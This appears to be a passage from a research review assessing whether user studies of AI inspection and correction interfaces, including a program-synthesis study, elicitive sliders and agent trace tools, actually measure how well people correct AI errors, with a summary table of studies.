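*Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) measured the effect of people's corrections. Twenty people taught a system a physical activity by demonstrating and describing it, then inspected what it had learned and corrected it. The program's completeness rose by 16.7%, but the 6.9% gain in correctness was not statistically significant. Most people had time for only one round of corrections. Eighteen of the 20 found correcting the system easy, so ease of use is not good evidence that the corrections worked.

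Users' preference for an interface is even weaker evidence that they can use it well. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) showed three people sliders representing what a system had learned about how they wanted it to ask for their input. All three preferred the sliders to a checklist, but this does not show that they would set the sliders well.

| Study | Who made the change | What the researchers measured | Corrected result |
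|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, quiz | Nobody | Accuracy and speed of answers about traces | Not measured |
| Yan and colleagues, benchmark | Software | Success on later tasks | Measured, without people |
| Zhao and colleagues, quiz | Nobody | Accuracy and speed of answers about traces | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues, audit | Software | Whether the required items existed | Partly measured, without people |
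| TalkTuner | Users | Ratings of transparency and experience | Not measured |
| Karny and colleagues, 2025 | Users | Trust, number of versions, final traits | Measured, with no clear change |
| Karny and colleagues, 2026 | Nobody | Accuracy of trait ratings | Not measured |
| *Interactive Program Synthesis* | Users | Completeness and correctness of the program | Measured, with a gain in completeness |
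| *Elicitive User Interfaces* | Nobody | Preference | Not measured |

Some experiments on evidence panels came closer to measuring how well people correct errors. Kambhamettu and colleagues graded the claims that students rewrote after using attribution gradients, and Spatharioti and colleagues recorded whether people chose the right car after a red number prompted them to search again. In both cases, people had easy access to the better evidence. VibeTrace and AgentGUI still need a comparable test, in which people find an error in a live run and redirect the agent, and someone else checks the finished work.
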